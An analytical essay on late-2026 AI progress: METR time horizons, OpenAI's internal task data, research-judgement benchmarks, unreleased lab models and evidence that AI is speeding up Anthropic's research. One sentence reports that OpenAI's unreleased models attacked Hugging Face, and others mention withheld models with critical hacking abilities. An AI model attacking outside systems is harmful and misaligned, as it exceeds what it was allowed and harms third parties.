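A model's unreliability matters less when its work is easy to check. Suppose a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent. In seven attempts, it has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once, and a program that recognizes correct answers can pick out a successful attempt. Real failures aren't independent, though. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved four reliably, ten some of the time and five never. Retrying would help with the ten. When no program can check the answers, someone has to read all seven and may choose a wrong one. This is a large part of why models can do so well in mathematics but disappoint at office work.

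### METR's results for November 2026

The Mythos figures are already out of date. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, and they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

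If β is still about 1, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success implies a horizon of nearly seven hours at 80% and 16 minutes at 99%. The doubling time is uncertain because it depends on the period and tasks chosen. In January, METR had found a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls within that range, and none of these estimates shows progress slowing.

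### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam accepts that the METR graph may be accurate for METR's tasks but thinks it badly misrepresents real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on how often AI completes tasks their own staff give it. He finds that AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

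He then compares these figures with the horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one scale. The expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

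The first two rows of this table give the success rates that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports for tasks in two length bands. The other two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
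| Fitted 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The fit reproduces Naam's 16 minutes, partly by luck, since his figure includes corrections and this one doesn't. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely changed. So models got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but may not have become much more reliable on short ones. The 80% estimate is less certain than the 50% one because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

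OpenAI's tasks may not be comparable with METR's, because the two measure different people's time. METR timed skilled people who had never seen the code, while OpenAI estimated human working time, presumably for staff who know the code well. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, and METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders it timed. The difference in familiarity could therefore account for the entire gap at 50%, but not for the 33-fold gap that Naam finds at 80%. Naam makes this point himself, though he puts the experts' advantage at up to tenfold.

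METR also gives every model the same set of tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. People usually give a capable assistant harder work, so OpenAI's success rates may understate the progress. Real assignments can also be vague or impossible, whereas METR removes tasks whose instructions turn out to be confusing. Naam says his corrections for this don't change his conclusions much.

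So Naam hasn't shown that METR's figures are wrong, because the two sets of data measure different things. But OpenAI's data are more relevant to whether a model could do a job, since real jobs include vague instructions and broken tools. They also come from a setting that ought to suit AI, a software company whose staff know the models unusually well.

OpenAI found that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for its inference and serving systems, which run finished models for users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the rate was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These results don't fit the simplest version of the sceptics' case, that models find checkable work easy and everything else hard, because coding would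 then have the highest rate. Some of the difference may reflect task length, if monitoring tasks are short and serving code takes days. But it also suggests that models struggle with large, unfamiliar systems that have many hidden requirements, even when a computer can test the code.

### Judgement about research

Models' ability to choose what to work on is harder to grade than their code, and the evidence on it conflicts. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

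In *TasteVal* (October 2026), by contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 had better judgement than human experts. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

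These results can be reconciled if models are good at steering research when results come back quickly but poor at judging an idea in advance. In TasteVal, the model learned from each experiment before choosing the next, and its progress could be measured. In TASTE, it had to predict which of two proposals experts would prefer, without testing either. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, because a model that noticed a flaw the experts had missed would be marked wrong. Still, someone running a research program has to make many decisions long before any results arrive, and TASTE resembles those decisions more closely than TasteVal does.

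Models also remain below human level on METR's own judgement tasks, though they are improving. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers graded the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

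Older models showed a similar weakness when given larger budgets. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the amount of money at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that amount. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial from July 2026 on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve on a record that volunteers had already improved greatly. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the time by roughly 1% and 1.5%, and the six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1%. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Much stronger models have come out since.

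OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions. iXBT quotes one pretraining specialist who was confident of this but not at all sure it would stay true for long.

### From tasks to jobs

Work can pass a test and still be unacceptable to the people who asked for it. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models fix bugs in real open-source software and automated tests check the fixes. According to METR's *Notes* in March 2026, maintainers of such software would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. METR cautioned that agents might do better with human feedback, which a new employee would also get. TechRadar reports the same problem inside OpenAI, where agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

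In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the strongest public ones, on real tasks from its own work (Kelly Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own capabilities index. The result comes from one small employer judging its own kind of work, and a model could narrowly miss the standard and still be worth using. But it is direct evidence about the latest models, and research for an AI think tank ought to suit them better than most jobs.

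A model that did every task in a job well might still fail at the job. Lee points out that tasks at work are connected, that goals change, and that people may disagree afterward about whether the work was any good. METR's tasks leave most of this out. Witkin, citing METR's own list of limitations, notes that in the original collection no task involved working with or against another agent, few tasks penalized a single mistake, and the surroundings rarely changed unless the model changed them. METR also scored the tasks for messiness, and none of the models it tested in early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

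Luna, the AI agent that ran a San Francisco shop at a loss, shows how a job can go wrong even when each task is easy. Any current model can answer a request for time off in seconds, and each approval may have looked reasonable on its own. But Luna approved them all without tracking who would be left to open the shop. A benchmark that tested each request separately would have missed the failure. Because Luna began on a weaker model, the trial doesn't show how often the best models of late 2026 would make the same mistake.

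### Whether the shortfall is closing

People who expect AGI soon reply that almost every weakness on this list has been shrinking, often faster than forecasters expected. Success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. When the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the forecaster who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder, reached about 12 hours, which made the guess look much too low. In the end, METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the guess, though it was measured on a harder set of tasks. Closing even a 33-fold gap would take only five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate.

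That arithmetic works only if performance on real work improves as fast as performance on METR's tasks. It has nearly kept pace when measured at a 50% success rate, but OpenAI's data suggest that it hasn't at 80%. The 80% result is the sceptics' best evidence, although it comes from one company over seven months and the mix of tasks may have changed.

OpenAI could largely settle whether real work lags further and further behind the benchmarks, as Naam claims, by keeping a fixed sample of this autumn's assignments and giving them to each new model. If the 80% horizon on those assignments doubled every 3.6 months from 16 minutes, it would pass two and a half hours by October 2027. A result near that would refute Naam's claim. If it were still under half an hour while METR's horizon kept doubling, the reply that reliability is catching up would be wrong.

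Neither outcome would show whether a model can do a whole job. Testing that would take the months-long comparison with ordinary workers that the charter's definition calls for, with both given the same tools, training and supervision. If the model did at least as well as the typical worker in most of the occupations tested, the view that today's systems fall well short would be wrong. If it kept failing where the typical worker succeeded, nobody could reasonably claim it meets the definition. Andon Labs could start by reopening its shop with the best model it can get in charge, and giving a few human beginners $100,000 each to run their own shops.

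## Whether unreleased models are much closer to AGI than public ones

Most of the failures that sceptics cite come from publicly available models, so they may already be out of date if labs have something much better in-house. Labs do have better models. In November 2026, METR disclosed that Anthropic had finished training three of them since the start of July. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes all three as better than any model the public has seen. People disagree about how much better they are. A lead of a few weeks would barely weaken the sceptics' case, but a lead of a year might undo a good part of it.

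### Unreleased models that outsiders know about

On July 19, 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. He said OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. In late November, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six. On this one skill, OpenAI's unreleased model was at most about four months ahead of a model that anyone could download.

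Outsiders first heard of Claude Mythos Preview in late March 2026, when a data leak exposed draft announcements of the model, which The Decoder quoted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model followed on April 7 and reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic gave access first to selected partners, though its staff had already been using the model. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access and release as separate events.

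OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face that summer, a sign that the company had something stronger than its public models. In mid-August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. The article also described an Anthropic model that the company did not plan to release. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) revealed two more Anthropic models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months in which their training finished.

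| Model | Existed by | Outsiders learned of it | How | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Mid-July 2025 | July 19, 2025 | OpenAI announced its result | Never under its own name |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 or earlier | Late March 2026 | Data leak | Selected partners, April 7, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mid-August 2026 or earlier | By mid-August 2026 | News of its delay | Selected organizations, September 3, 2026; subscribers soon after |
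| GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn 2026 or earlier | By autumn 2026 | News that OpenAI had dropped it | Never |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | August 14, 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | None planned |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August–September 2026 | November 5, 2026 | METR's assessment | Unreleased when METR reported |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September–October 2026 | November 5, 2026 | METR's assessment | Unreleased when METR reported |

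The models that were released came out within weeks or a few months of the first news about them. We know when training ended only for Anthropic's three numbered models, so that interval understates the full wait between training and release. For example, OpenAI's ten mathematical proofs of August 1 came from an internal model, so the company had a model of roughly Astra's class at least two weeks before the news of the delay.

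The table also includes only the cases that became public. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models" that it never intends to release, and METR's list includes one from 2022. Some of these are no stronger than the public models. Model 1 in Anthropic's August report, for example, was broadly similar to Mythos Preview.

A stronger model could remain undisclosed for months. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic issues its risk reports every three to six months. The August report covered models only up to July 15. A model that Anthropic finished on July 16 might therefore go unmentioned until the following February, unless it leaked or an outside evaluator wrote about it first.

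### Why a lab might keep its best model to itself

Safety concerns caused the best-known delays. The leaked drafts described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that models like it would find ways into software faster than defenders could respond. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic kept the model from general release until it had safeguards ready for a public version, Claude Fable 5. In the meantime, it ran Project Glasswing, which gave invited organizations access to the model to secure important software. Safety concerns also led OpenAI to slow Astra and later drop GPT-6.1 Astra.

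So far, though, labs have usually answered safety worries by restricting access to a model rather than shelving it. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the version that stayed invitation-only. The two differ in the coverage of their classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. A Fable customer got the same help as a Glasswing partner with a spreadsheet or a legal memo, and less help only with an exploit. This kind of withholding creates a large lead in hacking but hardly any in the breadth of ability that most definitions of AGI are about.

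Labs also fear copying. A rival can distill a model by collecting its answers in bulk and training its own model on them. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if the rival obtains roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and its model really improves at coding, hacking or biology. Rivals can't distill an unreleased model because they can't query it. Labs fear revealing their research methods too. The public version of METR's assessment lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

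Labs may also hold back a model because it is expensive to run. The leaked drafts called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. Serving customers also takes up chips that could be running experiments, so a lab may gain more by keeping even a profitable model for its own researchers. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. If a model is good at AI research, selling it would also let competitors use it for their own research.

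All of these reasons get stronger as models improve. A developer has little reason to hold back a model that can't break into computer systems or speed up research, so the short delays of 2025 and early 2026 are a doubtful guide to delays in 2027.

### Why the lead might be short

A lab cannot gain a long lead over public models just by withholding its own, because its rivals keep releasing theirs. If Anthropic shelved a model and OpenAI released an equally good one the next week, Anthropic's lead would be gone. A long lead requires either that every top lab withholds its best models at the same time, or that one lab is far ahead of its rivals' internal models too. The second seems unlikely given how often a different lab has taken the lead among public models.

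In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The lead of unreleased models over public ones would grow if the labs delayed releases but kept training at full speed, and would stay smaller if they slowed training instead. An AI commentator known as ChrisGPT had raised a related worry with Axios in August. He argued that if the other labs paced themselves and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first.

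Labs also have a financial reason to release their models, since customers pay for models they can use. Anthropic went public in November and raised about $81 billion, a record according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Shareholders will expect sales to match. But $81 billion can also pay for a lot of computing that brings in no revenue, so this reason is stronger for a lab that is short of cash than for the two or three richest.

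Leaks and boasting give reason to doubt that a lab could be far ahead in secret. They are often cited as evidence against any large lead, but a lab can be open about a model without releasing it, as OpenAI was with its olympiad model. The urge to announce results is strong. Levent Alpöge had his proof of the Riemann hypothesis late on a Sunday night and published it that Friday, the day after Anthropic's first day of trading. He called the timing "horrible" but wrote that he could not bear to wait longer.

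Labs are much more tempted to announce a proof than a model that makes their own staff more productive. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September, and the public got its first proper account of it in November.

### How far ahead Model 2 was

Outsiders know more about Model 2 than about any other unreleased model because of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14. Anthropic rated the model "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5 overall, though worse in some areas, and a noticeable improvement for much of the company's own work. It said the gap between the two models was smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier in the year.

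In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points to two measurements that seem to disagree. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a lead he converts to about one month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, which looks like much more than a month of progress.

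METR's curve can be used to convert test percentages into months, though only roughly. Suppose the scores are success rates and the test behaves like METR's tasks, with the slope β close to 1, as it was for Mythos Preview. The odds of success are then proportional to the time horizon.

- For Mythos 5, the odds are 0.503/0.497, or about 1.01.
- For Model 2, they are 0.628/0.372, or about 1.69.
- The ratio is 1.67. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that takes 3.6 × log₂ 1.67 ≈ 2.7 months.

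The research test suggests a lead of nearly three months, while the index suggests one month. Part of the difference arises because the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the research test, higher than Mythos 5. Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview is 8 points, which the same calculation converts to 1.7 months. Either the test is noisy or Anthropic gave up some research ability in Mythos 5 to gain something else. In both cases, Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 overstates how far the company had advanced.

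A model that improves mainly at one kind of work will gain little on a broad index like the AECI. thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 a full set of general skills because only its own staff would use it. That would explain why the model gained little on the index but a lot on research, and it fits Anthropic's remark that the model was worse than Mythos 5 in some areas.

Saturated tests may also have held the index down. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", and said this made it less confident than in earlier reports.

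Whether a model appears to be ahead of the trend can depend on the index used. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's public index, which combines 37 benchmarks, but it was well above the trend on Anthropic's own index, which probably draws on more internal tests. A lab whose tests resemble its own work will tend to detect progress in that work that outsiders using public benchmarks may miss.

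Converting points to months is also difficult because the result depends on how fast the index is rising. Anthropic estimated in the spring that it rose by about 15.5 points a year before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterward. A gain of 1.5 points takes about five weeks at the slower rate and less than three at the faster one. When all labs are progressing faster, a lab's lead in months can shrink even if its advantage in ability stays the same.

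thezvi himself suspects a much longer lead. Since Anthropic compared Model 2 with the jump to Mythos Preview, which he considers several release cycles' worth of progress, he presumes that Model 2 is multiple releases ahead for internal purposes. This seems to read too much into the comparison. Anthropic said that the improvement was smaller than that jump, which sets a ceiling on it and leaves open how far below the ceiling it was.

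The most reasonable reading of the numbers is that the lead in July was one to three months, which could still have mattered a good deal. METR, which saw a private version of the risk report, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

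### Models 3 and 4

Anthropic finished Model 4 two or three months after Model 2. If Model 2 was one to three months ahead of Mythos 5, and each month of work added about a month of progress, Model 4 was three to six months ahead of Mythos 5 when it was finished. Its lead over the best public model was probably smaller than that by November, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 during the autumn, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

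This is a chain of rough estimates, but METR's figures don't suggest a larger gap. METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi compares this with an earlier estimate of about 1.7, which is also within that interval, and attributes the increase to the internal models. If Models 3 and 4 were a year ahead of everything on sale, adding them to the chart should have raised the estimate more.

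This evidence carries weight because METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and, according to 80,000 Hours, saw test scores for every model Anthropic had built. Anthropic could have hidden a far stronger system only if METR's staff had missed it while looking for signs of unusually fast progress. However, Anthropic denied a small number of their requests for data, and the assessment stops in October and covers only one company. Nobody outside Google DeepMind has published anything comparable about its unreleased models.

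### What unreleased models have proved

The most striking evidence that unreleased models have a long lead over public ones comes from mathematics. In August, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. Claude had increased the share of these zeros known to lie where the hypothesis places them. By mid-November, Alpöge and Claude had proved that all of them do.

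The method adapts an argument from function fields, a related setting where mathematicians settled the equivalent problem long ago. That argument builds an auxiliary function with a zero of high "multiplicity", meaning that the function vanishes many times over at the same point. Such multiplicity is hard to find over the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work toward a suitable setting, and Claude found a substitute in a long chain of theta lifts, which are constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift replaces one unit of multiplicity. Claude's timeline of the work runs from October 6 to November 16, just under six weeks.

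The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had run the check himself and had seen at least three other mathematicians do the same. People will need much longer to understand the proof. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that a computer is far pickier than he is, but that he still has to work out why the theorem is true.

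An internal Anthropic model had also overturned two basic assumptions in theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps for 3SUM and *n*³ for APSP. Researchers had long assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used this to argue that many other problems must also be slow to solve. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that the model produced the proof, and that she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it.

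Nobody will notice the difference in practice. For a list of a million numbers, *n*² is only about 1.1% larger than *n*^1.9992, even before counting the overhead of a more complicated method. The result matters because a great deal of theory rested on the exponents being exactly 2 and 3.

The next day OpenAI published its results on 372 open problems, also from an internal model.

No one outside the labs has announced a result on the scale of the Riemann proof using a public model, even though thousands of mathematicians have subscriptions. This may reflect a long lead in unreleased models, but it may also reflect other advantages that Alpöge had over outside mathematicians. He is a number theorist who had been planning an attack on the problem since he was a student, and he worked for the company that makes the model. Few academics could pay for the six weeks of computing, which produced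 17 million lines of code. OpenAI's batch also depended on scale, since few academics would try a model on 4,000 problems.

To find out how much of its internal model's success comes from the model rather than the budget, a lab could test its best public model on problems that the internal model has solved but nobody has published. The mathematician, computing budget and software would stay the same. If the public model solved most of the problems, the internal model's lead would be small, and the famous proofs would mainly reflect how much effort the lab had put in.

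A lead in mathematics, however long, is weak evidence of how close a model is to AGI under most definitions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing to a model's score on the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, where GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. It might move a system from "Exceptional" to "Superhuman" in one subject on the scale from Morris and colleagues. The proofs don't directly test memory, reliability or long, messy work, where the public models are weakest. The Riemann project lasted for weeks, which counts in the models' favor, but an expert steered it and a computer could check every step.

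### What a lead would do to the time horizon

A lead in months is easier to picture as a change in the length of task a model can do. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the best public model has a horizon of 27 hours, then an unreleased model with a lead of *L* months has a horizon of

*h*(*L*) = 27 · 2^(*L*/3.6) hours.

With a lead of six months, for example, *L*/3.6 is 1.67 and 2 to that power is 3.17, so the horizon is about 86 hours. The last two columns of the table assume that β is still about 1.

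| Lead | Multiplier | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27 hours | nearly 7 hours | 16 minutes |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours | 12 hours | 29 minutes |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours | 21 hours | 52 minutes |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 272 hours | 68 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes |

The 50% horizons for the three leads are a little over one week, about two weeks and nearly seven weeks of human work, at 40 hours a week.

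The calculation assumes that unreleased models follow the same trend as public ones, only earlier, and that the trend continues beyond the longest tasks METR can measure well. It also assumes that the doubling time is known, which matters little for a short lead. A three-month lead would give 55 hours with a doubling time of 89 days, the fastest of METR's January estimates, and 37 hours with 196 days, the slowest. A twelve-month lead would give about 460 hours or 98 hours, so any claim about what a lab with a year's lead could do depends heavily on the assumed doubling time.

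Another assumption is that a model improves evenly across areas, but Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some and worse in others. A lab that trains a model for its own research might have one that is six months ahead of public models at running experiments but no better at anything else.

### Why a long horizon would not be enough for AGI

Even a 272-hour horizon would mainly measure software skill. A model with that horizon would succeed half the time at programming projects that take a skilled person seven weeks. Many human programmers would do worse. But software is a small part of the paid work that OpenAI's charter covers, and the horizon doesn't measure whether the model would remember one project when it started the next.

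OpenAI's records of its own staff's assignments suggest that a lead might make little difference on ordinary work. If the estimated length of task that models can complete 80% of the time really grew as slowly as it seemed to between March and October 2026, a seven-month lead would add only three minutes to that length.

The labs' own assessments don't describe unreleased AGI either. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1, a public model, remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". A newer internal model might have closed part of that gap. But METR examined Anthropic's research after the company had trained Models 3 and 4 and, according to McCandlish's summary, concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. These models have had the most help with AI research, from the people who understand them best. If they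 still need people for that work, they probably can't yet replace people in most other jobs.

Sam Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026 could still come true soon after these assessments, even without a long lead over public models. If a lab found a way for a model to retain what it learned on the job, so that it knew in June what a colleague had told it in March, its scores in mathematics and coding might hardly change. An index like the AECI might place it only a few weeks ahead of public models. But it would have overcome the limitation that best explains why current models fail so many definitions of AGI, and a lab could have such a model for months before any benchmark now in use detected the improvement.

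## Whether AI is speeding up the labs' own research

A lead of a few months would matter much more if a lab's unreleased models were helping to build their successors. Suppose a lab releases every model three months after its staff start using it. If the pace of progress doubles, the public is still three months behind, but the lab now makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six. The capability gap between the lab's internal models and those outsiders can test could therefore grow even if the release delay stayed the same.

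At the extreme, AI systems would do all the research. Many people would count this recursive self-improvement as decisive evidence of AGI, and The Indian Express calls it a key indicator. If a lab's research continued at the same pace without its human researchers, it would also meet one of the narrower standards that critics of the term "AGI" prefer.

The labs are openly trying to speed up their own research with AI. OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing to go public that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

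### What METR studied at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up the labs' own research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research and development. It also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR did this work from August 12 to October 29.

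METR's staff worked from records and conversations. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. thezvi quotes METR's summary of what they saw, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers
- the history of how efficiently Anthropic turned computing power into ability
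- computing power used for training, by type of work
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- lines of code written and money spent on running AI agents
- staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

METR's report came to about 100 pages. Outsiders can follow its analysis of benchmark scores in some detail, but they have to take much of the rest on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

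### Fitting two slopes to the scores

The public analysis uses the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. It relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who have sat different exams. In its usual form, the theory gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts that the model will score

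σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon curve and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best match all the known scores. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap.

The next step is to plot each model's ability against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date *T*:

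- before *T*, *C*(*t*) = *a* + *s*₁*t*
- after *T*, *C*(*t*) = *a* + *s*₁*T* + *s*₂(*t* − *T*).

The speed-up is the ratio of the slopes, *s*₂/*s*₁. METR could date unreleased models by the day each became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts them on the same timeline as the models that customers eventually got.

METR used this method, with the break in October 2025, to get its figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By that estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. If the earlier slope was about 15.5 points a year, as Anthropic estimated in the spring, the new slope is about 29 points a year (interval 23 to 43).

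METR based its broader judgement partly on the evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

### A steeper line or a single jump

The scores could also reflect a sudden jump, rather than just two lines that meet at a bend. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. 80,000 Hours calls his objection the strongest it has seen. If the fit allows for a jump, the slope afterward is only about 1.4 times the old one, compared with 1.9 times without a jump. Using the spring figure of 15.5 points a year, that difference comes to nearly 8 points over a year, so Ord's reading requires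 a jump equal to about six months of progress at the old pace.

The unreleased models help distinguish the two readings. If Mythos was a single jump and progress then returned to its old pace, later models would fall below the steep line, and adding them to the fit would lower the ratio. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that adding the unreleased models raised the ratio to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a step at Mythos and no other change.

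This makes a lasting change more likely but doesn't refute Ord, since even his version leaves a 40% speed-up. Three models over about four months also provide little data for distinguishing a slope of 1.9 from one of 1.4.

The estimate also depends on how the AECI's scale is built, because its points have no natural size. A gain on a hard benchmark counts for more the further the method places that benchmark above the easier ones, so spreading out the hard benchmarks makes recent progress look faster. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the spread of difficulty gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The published confidence interval leaves out this variation because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the index's inputs matters less, since METR got roughly the same answer when it dropped particular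 models or swapped benchmarks.

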